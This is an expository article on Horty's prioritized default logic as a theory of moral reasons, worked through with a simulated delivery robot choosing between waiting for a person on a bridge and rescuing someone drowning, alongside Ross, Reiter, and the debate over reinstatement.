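# Default logic for moral reasoning in artificial agents

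## Moral reasons, exceptions and default rules

Default logic is a formal system for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter devised it in the late 1970s for programs that must draw conclusions from incomplete information. The philosopher John Horty later ranked the rules and used the result as a theory of moral reasons, in which a stronger reason can defeat a weaker one. Since 2024, researchers have built Horty's logic into artificial agents that learn by trial and error. They want the agents' obligations to follow from reasons that people can inspect and correct.

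### A robot at a narrow bridge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz et al., 2024) sets out the problem in a small simulated grid with land in the north and south and water everywhere else, except for one narrow bridge. A delivery robot starts on a random field of the northern shore and has to bring a package to a random field on the southern shore as fast as it can. At each step it can move one field north, east, south or west, stay idle, or pull a person out of an adjacent water field.

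People wander this world aimlessly and sometimes fall off the bridge by accident. If the robot steps onto a bridge field where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. A person in the water drowns after a certain time unless someone helps.

Two facts therefore matter morally: whether a person is on the bridge, and whether a person is drowning. If neither holds, the robot can deliver its package. If someone is drowning, it should break off the delivery and help. If someone is on the bridge and in its way, it should wait on the shore until they have crossed. Both facts can hold without conflict, for example when the robot can pull the drowning person out from the northern shore without stepping onto the bridge. The hard case is when the person on the bridge blocks the only way to a person drowning beyond it. The robot cannot then both wait and rescue, and because standing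 still amounts to waiting, it cannot avoid the choice by doing nothing.

Baum and colleagues call this a moral dilemma in the weak sense that two moral requirements conflict, though one of the two acts may still be right. They don't try to settle which one. They ask that good reasons support whatever the robot does, and they distinguish the reasons that actually exist from the reasons the agent has. An agent with a poor set of reasons could be justified by the reasons it has and still do something that the actual reasons count against.

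### Reasons that can lose

Philosophers use the term pro tanto ("to that extent") reason for a consideration that counts for or against an act but that other reasons can outweigh. For example, the fact that someone is drowning is a pro tanto reason for a robot to attempt a rescue, but the robot may have a stronger reason to do something else. What an agent ought to do all things considered depends on all the reasons that bear on the case.

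The classic treatment is by the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930). *The Right and the Good* considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Ross thought that breaking the promise would be justified, but that the person would still recognise a duty to keep it, feel compunction (though not shame or repentance), and owe the friend something to make up for it.

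Ross said that the promise creates a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be a duty proper if it were not also of some other kind that matters morally. Ross apologised for the phrase, which is misleading. A prima facie duty is not strictly a duty, and "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas Ross meant an objective feature of the situation. He compared it to a force in physics. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in one direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, an act tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tends to be right because it relieves distress, but whether it is actually right depends on its whole nature.

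The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) notes that Ross's interpreters disagree about whether a prima facie duty is simply a moral reason. It describes each such duty as specifying a consideration for or against an act, to be weighed with the others, and that is enough to count as a pro tanto reason here.

Ross was arguing against two simpler theories. Kant held that some duties, such as telling the truth, admit no exceptions. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible, so any apparent conflict of duties is settled by comparing totals. Against Moore, Ross imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. He thought hardly anyone would find it self-evident that the one extra unit makes it a duty to break the promise, and that it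 would take a much larger difference to do so.

Ross thought that when prima facie duties conflict, one studies the situation until one forms the considered opinion that one of them is more pressing than the others, and that this is never more than an opinion. He denied that any principle leads from the separate reasons to the verdict. He did think some duties are generally more binding than others, and he put the duty not to injure people above the duty to do them good. That ranking matters in the bridge case, where waiting protects one person from being pushed and rescuing benefits another. Baum and colleagues give rescue the higher priority in their example, so not every believer in pro tanto reasons would accept their ranking.

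A machine needs a more explicit account of moral reasoning than considered opinion provides, and some philosophers have wanted one for human beings too. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) describe someone who has arranged to meet Emma for lunch and on the way finds a friend, Max, drowning in a canal. The person should obviously rescue Max, but Nair and Horty want to explain why. They ask how a single reason generates an "ought", and how two opposed reasons combine to support one outcome over the other. One answer in the literature is that an agent ought to do whatever it has an undefeated reason to do. A more general answer is that it ought to act when the reasons in favour outweigh the reasons against. Neither is much use to a programmer without an account of what defeating or outweighing consists in. Nair and Horty point out that standard logic and decision theory do not help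 here, because neither contains the ordinary notion of a reason.

### Why strict rules break down

The obvious first attempt is to give the robot two rules without exceptions. With the symbol ⊃ for the strict "if … then" of ordinary logic, they are:

- OnBridge ⊃ Wait
- Drowning ⊃ Rescue

These work as long as only one of the two facts holds. Suppose that both hold, and that the occupied bridge is the only way to the person in the water. The robot's information then also includes ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue), which means that it cannot do both. OnBridge gives Wait and Drowning gives Rescue, so together they give Wait ∧ Rescue, which contradicts ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue). In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so one could also derive from the same premises that the robot should ignore both people and deliver the package.

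One can try to repair the first rule by writing the exception into it:

- OnBridge ∧ ¬Drowning ⊃ Wait

This removes the contradiction but creates new problems. When the drowning person is within reach of the northern shore, the robot can and should do both things, yet the amended rule no longer gives it a reason to keep off the bridge. So the exception needs its own exception. If another rescuer has already reached the person in the water, the robot should wait, unless that rescuer is getting into difficulties, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* makes a general point about laws of nature that also applies to moral rules. A complete list of exceptions would be hopelessly cumbersome, and nobody could write it, because it would have to include cases that no one has yet met or imagined.

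The amended rule is also too demanding, because the robot must establish that nobody is drowning before it can conclude that it should wait. If it cannot see all of the water, it may never establish this, and the rule will then give it no obligation to wait, even when someone is plainly standing on the bridge.

The amended rule also has a philosophical problem. Once someone is drowning, it provides no reason to wait, whereas for Ross that reason would still be present but outweighed. A robot built this way could not represent the fact that pushing someone off a bridge counts against an act even when the act is a rescue.

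The problem comes from a property of deduction called monotonicity. If some premises entail a conclusion, then any larger set containing those premises entails it too. In symbols, if Γ ⊢ A, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ A for any further premises Δ. Mathematics depends on this property, since a theorem stays proved as others are added. But it prevents the robot from making exceptions. If OnBridge is enough to derive Wait, then OnBridge together with Drowning is also enough, and nothing the robot learns later can remove the conclusion.

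In a nonmonotonic logic, a conclusion can stop following when new information is added, even if none of the old information was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* illustrates this with the stock example of a bird named Tweety. People who know only that Tweety is a bird infer that it flies, because birds usually do. When they learn that Tweety is a penguin or a kiwi, they take the inference back. Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly, but those two facts no longer justify the conclusion.

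A drawback of default rules is that a reasoner can no longer derive a conclusion from part of its information, store it and rely on it from then on, because the conclusion holds only relative to everything the reasoner knew at the time. Ordinary deduction still works, so facts taken as certain keep all their strict consequences. Only conclusions that rest on rules with possible exceptions can be withdrawn.

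### Reiter's default rule

Artificial intelligence researchers ran into the problem in the 1960s, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were designing a formal language in which programs could reason about actions. They found that a program needs some way to presume that an action will succeed once a short list of conditions holds, without first ruling out every conceivable mishap. Several formal systems for such presumptions appeared around 1980, and Reiter's became the basis of the work on moral reasons. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979, followed by a journal article of the same title in 1980), Reiter treated conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may well modify or overturn.

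The page *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* lists the parts of his rule as a prerequisite, one or more justifications, and a consequent, or conclusion. With a single justification the rule has the form

α : β / γ

and permits the following step: if α is established, and β is consistent with what the reasoner believes, conclude γ. The justification β needs no evidence in its favour. It only has to be something that the reasoner's beliefs do not rule out. For birds the rule is

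Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

Suppose the reasoner knows only that Tweety is a bird. The prerequisite holds and Flies(Tweety) is consistent with what the reasoner knows, so it concludes that Tweety flies. If the reasoner then learns that Tweety is a penguin, and has the strict rule that penguins do not fly, the prerequisite still holds. But the reasoner's information now entails ¬Flies(Tweety), so the justification fails and the rule about birds does not apply. That rule does not need to mention penguins, and a programmer can later account for kiwis by adding a fact about them without changing it.

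β has to be consistent with all the reasoner's beliefs, including those that the default rules produce, so the reasoner cannot just check each rule once against the initial facts. It has to find a stable set of beliefs, called an extension, in which it has applied every applicable rule and no conclusion undermines the justification for another. A collection of rules can have several extensions or none.

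In the bird rule, the justification and the conclusion are the same statement. Such rules are common, and Horty shortens them to X → Y, which means "given X, conclude Y by default". Unlike the strict ⊃, the arrow does not mean that Y is true whenever X is, so we cannot infer that X is false from the fact that Y is false. For example, a robot that does not wait cannot conclude from this that the bridge is empty.

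For the bridge this gives two default rules, here the *wait rule* and the *rescue rule*:

- OnBridge → Wait
- Drowning → Rescue

When a default rule is used in moral reasoning, its conclusion is an act that the premise supports, not a prediction. In Nair and Horty's example, a promise to meet Emma for lunch is a reason to meet her, but it need not be evidence that the meeting will take place. For them, the reason is the premise, such as the fact that someone is drowning, and the rule specifies what that fact supports. Thomason (2012), in a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, similarly describes Horty's proposal as the view that reasons are the premises of the default rules that a reasoner actually uses.

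Reiter's logic alone does not determine whether the robot should cross the bridge. In the penguin case a strict fact blocked the default, but here two defaults conflict and no strict fact favours either. Applying either the wait rule or the rescue rule makes the other's conclusion inconsistent with the robot's beliefs, so there are two extensions, one with Wait and one with Rescue. Reiter's own example of such a conflict, which Thomason recounts, was Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker (and so by default a pacifist) and a Republican (and so by default not one).

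Horty's remedy is to add a priority order on the rules and define when a rule is triggered, conflicted or defeated. If the rescue rule ranks higher, only the extension with Rescue remains. This is more definite than anything in Ross, who would probably have had doubts about it. He held that promises normally come before doing good to others, but that the order reverses when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. A single fixed ranking of the two rules cannot express this reversal. Expressing it would require either finer rules that distinguish trivial promises from serious ones or a ranking that can change with the circumstances.

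### Learning from reward

The agents that use this logic are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. At each step the program is in some *state*, which in the bridge setting covers where the robot, the people and the destination are. It chooses a *move* (the technical literature has "action"), and the world passes to a new state, partly by chance, since people wander and fall. The program then receives a *reward*, a number that its designers have assigned to that transition, such as a positive number when the package arrives. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a move to every state, and learning adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less, which favours quick delivery. Baum and colleagues describe the method as, in a sense,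 instrumental rationality in working form, because the agent learns efficient means to whatever ends the rewards encode. If the rewards concern only packages, a person in the water does not affect the best policy unless they happen to change the delivery. Baum and colleagues therefore label each state with the morally relevant facts that hold in it, and these labels supply the premises for the wait rule and the rescue rule.

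## How triggering, conflict and defeat determine what binds

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), Horty extends Reiter's logic with a ranking of the rules and a test for which rules a reasoner may accept together. A set of rules passes the test if it contains exactly the rules that bind someone who accepts that set, and most of the test's complexity is in the definition of "bind".

The account starts from a *default theory*, written ⟨W, D, <⟩. W is the background information, the statements the reasoner takes as certain. D is a set of default rules. < is the priority order on those rules, where δ < δ′ means that δ′ is stronger than δ. No rule is stronger than itself, and if δ < δ′ and δ′ < δ″, then δ < δ″. Horty also gives a version in which the reasoner infers the priority order, but here it is fixed in advance.

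The order need not rank every pair of rules. *Believing in Default Rules*, by Andersen and Rendsvig, reports Horty's two reasons, that some rules are incommensurable and others are equally strong. A strict order leaves the pair unranked in both cases, so Andersen and Rendsvig prefer an order that can also mark two rules as equal. When unranked rules conflict, the theory may leave the choice open, and philosophers disagree about what the agent then ought to do.

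A *scenario* is any subset S of D. It represents the rules the reasoner has accepted, not a situation in the world. A robot with the wait rule and the rescue rule has four scenarios: neither rule, only the wait rule, only the rescue rule, or both. Ten rules would give 1,024 scenarios. A *proper scenario* is one that an ideal reasoner could accept.

### The definitions

Each definition is relative to a scenario S. Prem(δ) is the premise of a rule δ, Conc(δ) is its conclusion, and Conc(S) is the set of conclusions of the rules in S.

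- **Triggered(S)** contains every rule δ in D such that W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ).
- **Conflicted(S)** contains every rule δ in D such that W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ).
- **Defeated(S)** contains every rule δ in D for which there is a rule δ′ in Triggered(S) such that δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ).
- **Binding(S)** contains every rule that is in Triggered(S) and in neither Conflicted(S) nor Defeated(S).

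A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions the reasoner has accepted. In the bridge setting, the premises are among the facts, so the accepted conclusions don't affect which rules are triggered. They matter when one rule's conclusion supplies the premise of another. Suppose the robot can hear but cannot see the water, and that it has the extra rule Splash → Drowning. If W contains Splash but not Drowning, the rescue rule is triggered only in scenarios that contain the splash rule.

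A rule is conflicted if the reasoner is already committed to the opposite of its conclusion, regardless of the rule's rank. For example, if the robot accepts the wait rule and cannot both wait and rescue, the rescue rule is conflicted even if it ranks higher.

A rule is defeated if a higher-ranked triggered rule supports something incompatible with the first rule's conclusion. The higher-ranked rule does not have to be in S. If it did, a reasoner could protect a lower-ranked rule by accepting it and leaving the higher-ranked one out.

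Andersen and Rendsvig also point out that a single strong rule takes priority over any number of weaker rules whose conclusions it contradicts. If the rescue rule outranks five separate reasons for staying off the bridge, it defeats all five.

The definition of defeat needs W to handle the bridge example. Rescue and Wait contradict each other only given the fact that the robot cannot do both here, so without W neither rule would defeat the other and the ranking would have no effect. Horty's lecture slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, leave W out and require the stronger conclusion to contradict the weaker one by itself. That is enough for Tweety, since "flies" and "does not fly" contradict each other directly. The definition in the book, as Andersen and Rendsvig restate it, includes W.

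On Horty's simple definition, a scenario is proper if

S = Binding(S).

This equation requires the reasoner to accept every rule that binds and no others. Horty calls scenarios that satisfy the equation *stable*. He regards the definition as preliminary but uses it through most of the book.

### Beliefs, reasons and the ideal reasoner

A proper scenario S generates a *belief set*, or extension:

E = Th(W ∪ Conc(S)),

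where Th stands for everything that follows logically from the statements in the brackets. Horty describes an extension as a belief set that an ideal reasoner might settle on, given the information in the theory.

An ideal reasoner is ideal only in its logic. It draws every consequence of what it accepts, which no actual person or program could do because there are infinitely many, and it never overlooks a triggered rule or a contradiction. It has no special access to moral truth, so if someone gives it a bad ranking, it will draw bad conclusions without making any logical mistake. The word "might" is there because some theories have several proper scenarios. Andersen and Rendsvig treat each resulting belief set as one possible equilibrium.

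For Horty, the premise of every *triggered* rule is a reason, even if the reasoner does not use the rule. This definition is slightly wider than Thomason's, and the difference matters for Ross's view that an outweighed duty does not disappear. In the bridge dilemma, the robot does not use the wait rule if the rescue rule is stronger, but the wait rule is still triggered, so the person on the bridge is still a reason to wait. Horty uses the term "good reasons" for those provided by binding rules, meaning that they are forceful or persuasive in the context of the scenario.

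One could instead call the rule the reason. Horty thought the choice between premise and rule was "largely arbitrary", but Pandžić (2019) disagrees in *Reifying Default Reasons in Justification Logic*. He uses a logic in which every reason has a name that records both the premise and the step from premise to conclusion, so another reason can attack that step directly. The choice makes little difference to the definitions above, because they mention premises, conclusions and rules separately.

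Andersen and Rendsvig object, more seriously, that untriggered rules never affect what Horty's reasoner believes. In their example, you have to reply to a wedding invitation, and the only other person invited is your aunt Petunia. Her going would be a reason for you to go, because you like her company, and so would her staying away, because without you nobody would be there. You don't know whether she will go, so neither rule is triggered, and on Horty's account you have no reason to accept, even though you would accept whichever you found out. Andersen and Rendsvig think you should accept, and they build a logic in which an accepted rule X → Y normally supports a belief in the strict conditional X ⊃ Y, even when X is unknown.

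That logic has a drawback, which they acknowledge. Someone who believes that a match will light if struck must also believe that it will light if struck while wet. The reasoner has to accept every consequence of the strict conditional, including those the default rule was supposed to leave open. A robot with poor sensors might face this problem, but one that knows for certain whether the bridge is occupied and whether anyone is drowning does not.

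### The bridge dilemma, scenario by scenario

Take the hard case, in which a person on the bridge blocks the only way to someone drowning beyond it. The theory is:

- W = {OnBridge, Drowning, ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue)}
- D = {OnBridge → Wait, Drowning → Rescue}
- wait rule < rescue rule

Both premises are in W, so both rules are triggered in every scenario. The rescue rule is stronger, and Rescue together with W entails ¬Wait, so the wait rule is also defeated in every scenario. Only the set of conflicted rules depends on the scenario.

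| Scenario S | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | S = Binding(S)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | None | Wait rule | Rescue rule | No |
| Wait rule only | Rescue rule | Wait rule | None | No |
| Rescue rule only | Wait rule | Wait rule | Rescue rule | Yes |
| Both rules | Both rules | Wait rule | None | No |

If the robot accepts neither rule, it has overlooked the rescue rule, which binds. If it accepts only the wait rule, it has accepted a defeated rule. Accepting the wait rule makes the rescue rule conflicted, but the rescue rule is still triggered and still defeats the wait rule. If the robot accepts both, its conclusions contradict W. A contradiction entails everything, including the negation of each conclusion, so both rules are conflicted and neither binds.

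Only the scenario containing just the rescue rule reproduces itself. Its belief set contains Rescue, the three statements in W, and everything that follows from them, including ¬Wait. In the moral reading, the robot ought to attempt the rescue and ought not to wait.

Reiter's unranked logic gave two extensions for this case, and the ranking has removed one of them. Andersen and Rendsvig cite Horty's general result that, when the set of rules is finite, every extension of a ranked theory is also a Reiter extension of the unranked theory. Ranking a finite set of rules can therefore remove outcomes but can't add new ones. All the moral content of the choice is in the ranking. If the wait rule were ranked highest, as Ross might have preferred, the same calculation would leave only the scenario with the wait rule.

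Suppose instead that the robot can reach the drowning person from the northern shore. The two acts are then compatible, so ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue) is removed from W. The two conclusions no longer contradict each other, so there is no conflict or defeat in any scenario. Both rules bind in all four scenarios, so the only scenario that equals its own binding set is the one containing both rules. The robot should keep off the bridge and pull the person out. The ranking is unchanged but doesn't affect the result. The strict rule with a written exception failed in this case, but here the programmer only has to change one fact and no rules.

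### Rules that support themselves

The simple definition allows some bad scenarios. Suppose that W is empty and the only rule is A → A. In the scenario that contains this rule, A is an accepted conclusion, so the premise holds and the rule is triggered. Nothing conflicts with the rule or defeats it, so it binds and the scenario meets the definition. The reasoner then believes A with no support except A itself. Horty calls the missing property groundedness.

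Nobody would write A → A on purpose, but it is easy to write two rules that form a circle by accident. Suppose that a robot has the rules Drowning → Alarm and Alarm → Drowning, because people usually raise the alarm when someone is drowning and an alarm usually means that someone is. Even if the robot has no information about the water and has heard no alarm, a scenario with both of these rules and the rescue rule passes the simple test. On that scenario, the robot ought to rescue someone.

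Horty's repair, in an appendix to the book, builds the scenario up in stages from nothing. To test a scenario S, one constructs a sequence of sets:

- S₀ = ∅
- Sᵢ₊₁ = the rules in Triggered(Sᵢ) that are in neither Conflicted(S) nor Defeated(S)

S is proper if it equals the union of all the stages. At each stage, a rule can enter only if its premise follows from W and the conclusions of the rules at the stage before. Conflict and defeat, however, are relative to the complete scenario S.

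For the rule A → A, stage 0 and W are both empty, so A does not follow from anything and the rule never enters a later stage. The union of the stages is therefore empty and does not equal the scenario under test. The empty scenario passes, so the reasoner believes only logical truths. The circular rules about the alarm and drowning never enter for the same reason.

The splash rule shows why the definition evaluates rules against the complete scenario. Let W = {OnBridge, Splash, ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue)}, and add Splash → Drowning to the two bridge rules, with the rescue rule ranked above the wait rule. At the start, the robot has heard a splash but has not concluded that anyone is drowning, so the wait rule is triggered but the rescue rule isn't. A robot that accepted each rule as soon as it was triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated would commit to waiting, and would then infer that someone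 was drowning.

Of the eight scenarios, only the one containing the splash rule and the rescue rule passes the test. Relative to this scenario, the wait rule is both conflicted and defeated, so it can never enter the sequence. Stage 1 contains only the splash rule. Its conclusion, Drowning, triggers the rescue rule, so stage 2 contains both rules, and nothing changes after that. The union of the stages therefore equals the scenario.

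The staged definition requires a candidate scenario S from the start, so it is a way to check that S rests on the facts, not a method for finding a proper scenario. Andersen and Rendsvig note that the staged test is stricter than the simple one, since Horty proved that every scenario that passes the staged test is also stable.

### Theories with no proper scenario

The other fault is that sometimes no set of rules passes the test. Suppose W = {A} and the rules are A → B and B → ¬B, with the second stronger. Then A supports B, but accepting B gives the reasoner a stronger reason to reject it.

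If the reasoner accepts neither rule, A → B is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated, so it binds and the reasoner should have accepted it. If the reasoner accepts only A → B, then B follows and triggers B → ¬B. That rule is conflicted, because the reasoner has already accepted B, but it is triggered and stronger, so it defeats A → B. Neither rule then binds, so the reasoner should have accepted neither, which is the first case again. The scenario with only B → ¬B fails because the rule isn't triggered without B, and the scenario with both rules fails because B and ¬B contradict each other.

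The ranking causes this. If the rules are unranked, or A → B is the stronger rule, then nothing defeats A → B, and the scenario containing only that rule is stable. The staged definition can't fix this, because it only rules out more scenarios.

Horty gives a nearly identical example and lists three possible responses. The first is to restrict the form of the rules so that vicious circles cannot arise. The second is to generalise the definition of a proper scenario with tools from the theory of truth, which deals with sentences that are false if true and true if false. The third is to tolerate such circles, which he thinks is benign for someone who accepts only what every belief set contains.

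Allowing cases with no belief sets seems too permissive for a robot, which needs an instruction. If there are no belief sets, every statement is trivially contained in all of them, so the reasoner would have to accept everything unless someone adds a special clause for this case. The robot would get either every instruction or none.

The agents built for the bridge setting avoid both faults by following something like the first response. Each rule goes directly from a morally relevant fact to an act. The facts come from labels on the state, and no rule's conclusion can serve as another rule's premise. For example, whether someone is drowning does not depend on whether the robot accepts an obligation to rescue them.

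So the same rules are triggered in every consistent scenario, namely those whose premises are in W. No rule can support itself, because its premise must be in W before the robot accepts anything. A stable scenario therefore passes the staged test at the first stage.

A proper scenario also always exists, as long as the facts in W are consistent. To find one, we list the triggered rules and remove the defeated ones. Defeat depends only on which rules are triggered, so the remaining list is the same whatever the robot accepts. We then accept the remaining rules one at a time, skipping any whose conclusion contradicts W together with the conclusions already accepted. At the end, every accepted rule binds and every skipped rule is conflicted. If unranked rules conflict, accepting them in a different order can lead to a different proper scenario.

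Because the rules are one-step, the robot can't use this logic to work out the facts. Someone has to decide outside the logic whether a splash means a person is drowning. That label is then certain in W, even though the evidence may not justify certainty.

### A defeated rule that still defeats

The definition of defeat has a further oddity, and one-step rules do not avoid this one. Suppose that A, B and C all hold, with three rules ranked upwards in this order:

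- A → X ∧ Y
- B → ¬X
- C → X

For example, let A be a distress call, which supports crossing the bridge (X) and radioing the coastguard (Y). Let B be someone being on the bridge, which supports not crossing, and let C be someone drowning on the far side, which supports crossing.

The C rule defeats the B rule. The B rule still defeats the A rule, because the B rule is triggered and outranks the A rule, and ¬X contradicts X ∧ Y. Only the C rule binds, so the robot ought to cross. It has no obligation to radio the coastguard, even though the only objection to the A rule was to crossing, which the robot is doing anyway.

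A programmer could avoid this by splitting the A rule into A → X and A → Y, since nothing contradicts A → Y. But then an obligation to call for help depends on whether somebody wrote one rule or two, which is uncomfortable. Splitting is also wrong when the two parts belong together, for example when half of a two-part treatment is useless alone.

The general question is called *reinstatement*. In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, Prakken defines it as the case where argument B defeats argument A, argument C strictly defeats B, and A then counts as justified again. Most nonmonotonic logics allow this. Horty argued against it in *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001), where he criticised two systems for representing legal and other defeasible arguments, one of them by Prakken and Giovanni Sartor.

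Prakken distinguishes direct from indirect reinstatement, and Horty objects only to the direct kind, where all three arguments disagree about the same final conclusion. An example of Horty's concerns Tweety again. Tweety flies because it is a bird, does not fly because it is a penguin, and does fly because it is a magic penguin. Horty thinks that the reason Tweety flies is that it is a magic penguin. That it is a bird should no longer count. One might not care, since the conclusion is right either way, so Horty gives a case in which the conclusion comes out wrong:

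- Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires.
- New Microsoft employees tend to have less than half a million.
- New Microsoft employees in department X have at least half a million.

The more specific rule is stronger in each case. For a new employee in department X, the rule about the department defeats the rule about new employees. If this reinstates the rule about employees in general, we should conclude that the new employee is a millionaire. That seems plainly wrong, because this person is still a new employee and we have learned only that they have at least half a million.

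The structure is the same as in the coastguard case. Having a million entails having half a million and something more, just as X ∧ Y entails X and something more. Horty's simple definition of defeat gives the right result about Microsoft for the same reason it gives the wrong result about the radio.

Prakken agrees that the general rule about employees should not apply, but he thinks Horty has misidentified the problem. In his view, the three rules leave out the fact that new employees are exceptions to the general rule, and remain so even if those in department X are exceptions among new employees. If we add this as a separate clause that switches the general rule off, the rule stays off and reinstatement does no harm.

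He then gives cases in which reinstatement seems right. In one, the acceptable prison sentence is up to six years for theft, no more than three for theft out of poverty, and only more than four for theft during riots. The rule about riots is strongest and the general rule about theft is weakest. Prakken concludes that a poor person who steals during a riot should get between four and six years. On Horty's simple definition, only the rule about riots would bind, and it sets no maximum.

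In another of Prakken's cases, John says that the suspect stabbed the victim, Bob says that the suspect did not kill the victim, and Al says that the suspect killed the victim. Al is more credible than Bob, and Bob is more credible than John. Prakken thinks it quite reasonable to accept John's statement, since Al has overruled Bob, the only witness against it.

His explanation is that these cases involve different kinds of reasoning. With statistical generalisations, we should use the most specific information we have, so information about new employees replaces information about employees. Reasons about punishment may just outweigh each other. In that case, a reason that has itself been outweighed shouldn't keep suppressing others. Bodanza and Alessio (2017), in *Rethinking specificity in defeasible reasoning and its effect in argument reinstatement*, also trace the problem to specificity.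 They found that fallacious justifications arise when a system reinstates arguments that are not the most specific available.

Prakken's explanation seems right to me about the bridge: the wait rule and the rescue rule are reasons to be weighed against each other, and neither is an exception to the other. So the coastguard case belongs with the theft case, and the robot should radio.

### Horty's refined definition

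Horty revised the definition of defeat in a later chapter of *Reasons as Defaults*. Andersen and Rendsvig reproduce the new version. A rule δ is defeated in a scenario S if there is a set D′ of triggered rules, all stronger than δ, and a set S′ of accepted rules, all weaker than every rule in D′, such that

- W ∪ Conc((S − S′) ∪ D′) is consistent, and
- W ∪ Conc((S − S′) ∪ D′) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ).

Roughly, the reasoner tries to add the stronger rules D′ to the scenario. To make room, it may discard accepted rules, but only ones weaker than the rules it adds. If the result is consistent and contradicts δ, δ is defeated.

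In the coastguard case, one scenario contains the A rule and the C rule. To defeat the A rule, the reasoner would have to add the B rule, which concludes ¬X. But the C rule supports X, and the reasoner can't discard the C rule because it is stronger than the B rule. Adding the B rule would therefore make the scenario inconsistent, so the A rule is not defeated. This scenario is now the only stable one, and the robot both crosses and radios. The refined definition gives the same answer as before in the original bridge dilemma.

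The refined definition also lets several rules jointly defeat another. Suppose two people are in the water and a hat is floating nearby. The robot has enough charge for any two of three acts: pulling one person out, throwing a float to the other, and fetching the hat. The rule about the hat is the weakest. Under the simple definition, nothing defeats it, because either rescue alone is compatible with fetching the hat. There are three proper scenarios, one for each pair of acts, and in two of them the robot fetches the hat and abandons a person. Under the refined definition, the two rescue rules jointly defeat the rule about the hat, so only the scenario with both rescues remains.

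A similar problem arises when it is uncertain whether two acts exclude each other. Nair and Horty point out that a reasoner should settle whether the acts are compatible before deciding which to do. Otherwise it might decide that it ought to do both and infer that both are possible, which is wishful thinking. Suppose that ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue) is no longer in W but is the conclusion of a default rule about blocked bridges that is stronger than the wait and rescue rules. The simple definition then allows a scenario in which the robot accepts Wait and Rescue and rejects the bridge rule. The refined definition excludes this scenario because the rescue rule and the bridge rule together defeat the wait rule.

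But the refined definition brings back the problem Horty originally complained about. The Microsoft case has the same structure as the coastguard case, so the definition again implies that the new employee in department X is a millionaire, unless a further rule switches off the generalisation about employees.

The refined definition also does worse on another of Horty's examples, which Prakken discusses. Larry is a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood. Lawyers are rich but public defenders are not, and people who live in Brentwood are rich but people who rent there are not. Each specific rule outranks its own general rule, but there is no ranking across the two pairs. Larry seems not to be rich, since a better reason defeats each reason for thinking that he is, and the simple definition gives this answer. On the refined definition, a scenario with both general rules is also stable.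 To defeat the rule about lawyers, the reasoner would have to add the rule about public defenders, which conflicts with the rule about Brentwood residents. It can't first remove the Brentwood rule, because those two rules are unranked. Each general rule therefore prevents the other's defeat, and the theory no longer settles whether Larry is rich.

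## Reasons that re-rank or cancel other reasons

In the logic described so far, someone has to write down the ranking of reasons before the robot meets any case. But people argue about which reasons should count for more, and the answer often depends on the circumstances. A chapter of Horty's book covers two extensions of the logic that deal with this. The first lets the reasoner infer the ranking with default rules, and the second lets one reason cancel another without outweighing it.

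### Rules that rank other rules

Nair and Horty list several sources of priority. A rule about penguins outranks one about birds because it is more specific. A meteorologist's forecast outranks a passer-by's because it is more reliable, and a colonel's order outranks a major's because the colonel has more authority. Another important source is reasoning about the reasons themselves. Lawyers, for example, often argue about which of two considerations matters more and back their claims with further reasons, which may need support in turn.

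This looks circular, because the ranking guides the very reasoning that is supposed to establish it. Horty's solution is to treat claims about rank like any other conclusions. A *variable priority theory* ⟨W, D⟩ has no separate order. Each rule has a name, and statements such as "wait rule < rescue rule" can be in W or be the conclusions of default rules. W also contains two axioms about rank: if δ < δ′, then it is not the case that δ′ < δ; and if δ < δ′ and δ′ < δ″, then δ < δ″. Each scenario S then generates its own ranking:

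δ <ₛ δ′ if and only if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ δ < δ′.

One rule ranks above another, relative to a candidate set of rules S, when the facts and the accepted conclusions entail that it does. If <ₛ is this ranking, then S is proper for ⟨W, D⟩ if it is proper, by the earlier definition, for the theory ⟨W, D, <ₛ⟩. We therefore test each candidate set under the ranking it supports.

For example, suppose that the Drowning label covers anyone who will drown without help, including a swimmer who is calm and can stay afloat for a while. In that case the robot has time to let the person on the bridge cross first. W is {OnBridge, Drowning, Calm, ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue)} plus the two axioms. D contains the wait rule, the rescue rule and three rules about rank:

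- **Urgency rule:** ⊤ → (wait rule < rescue rule)
- **Calm rule:** Calm → (rescue rule < wait rule)
- **Precedence rule:** ⊤ → (urgency rule < calm rule)

Here ⊤ is a statement that is always true, so the urgency rule and the precedence rule are always triggered.

Five rules give 32 scenarios, but we don't need to check each one. If a scenario contradicts W, all its rules are conflicted, so it cannot be proper. In every other scenario, the precedence rule is triggered and nothing opposes it, so it binds and a proper scenario must contain it. The calm rule then outranks the urgency rule and defeats it, because their conclusions contradict each other by the first axiom. Without the urgency rule, nothing conflicts with the calm rule, so it binds too. The wait rule now outranks the rescue rule and defeats it. The only remaining candidate contains the precedence, calm and wait rules. It equals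 its own binding set, so the robot ought to wait.

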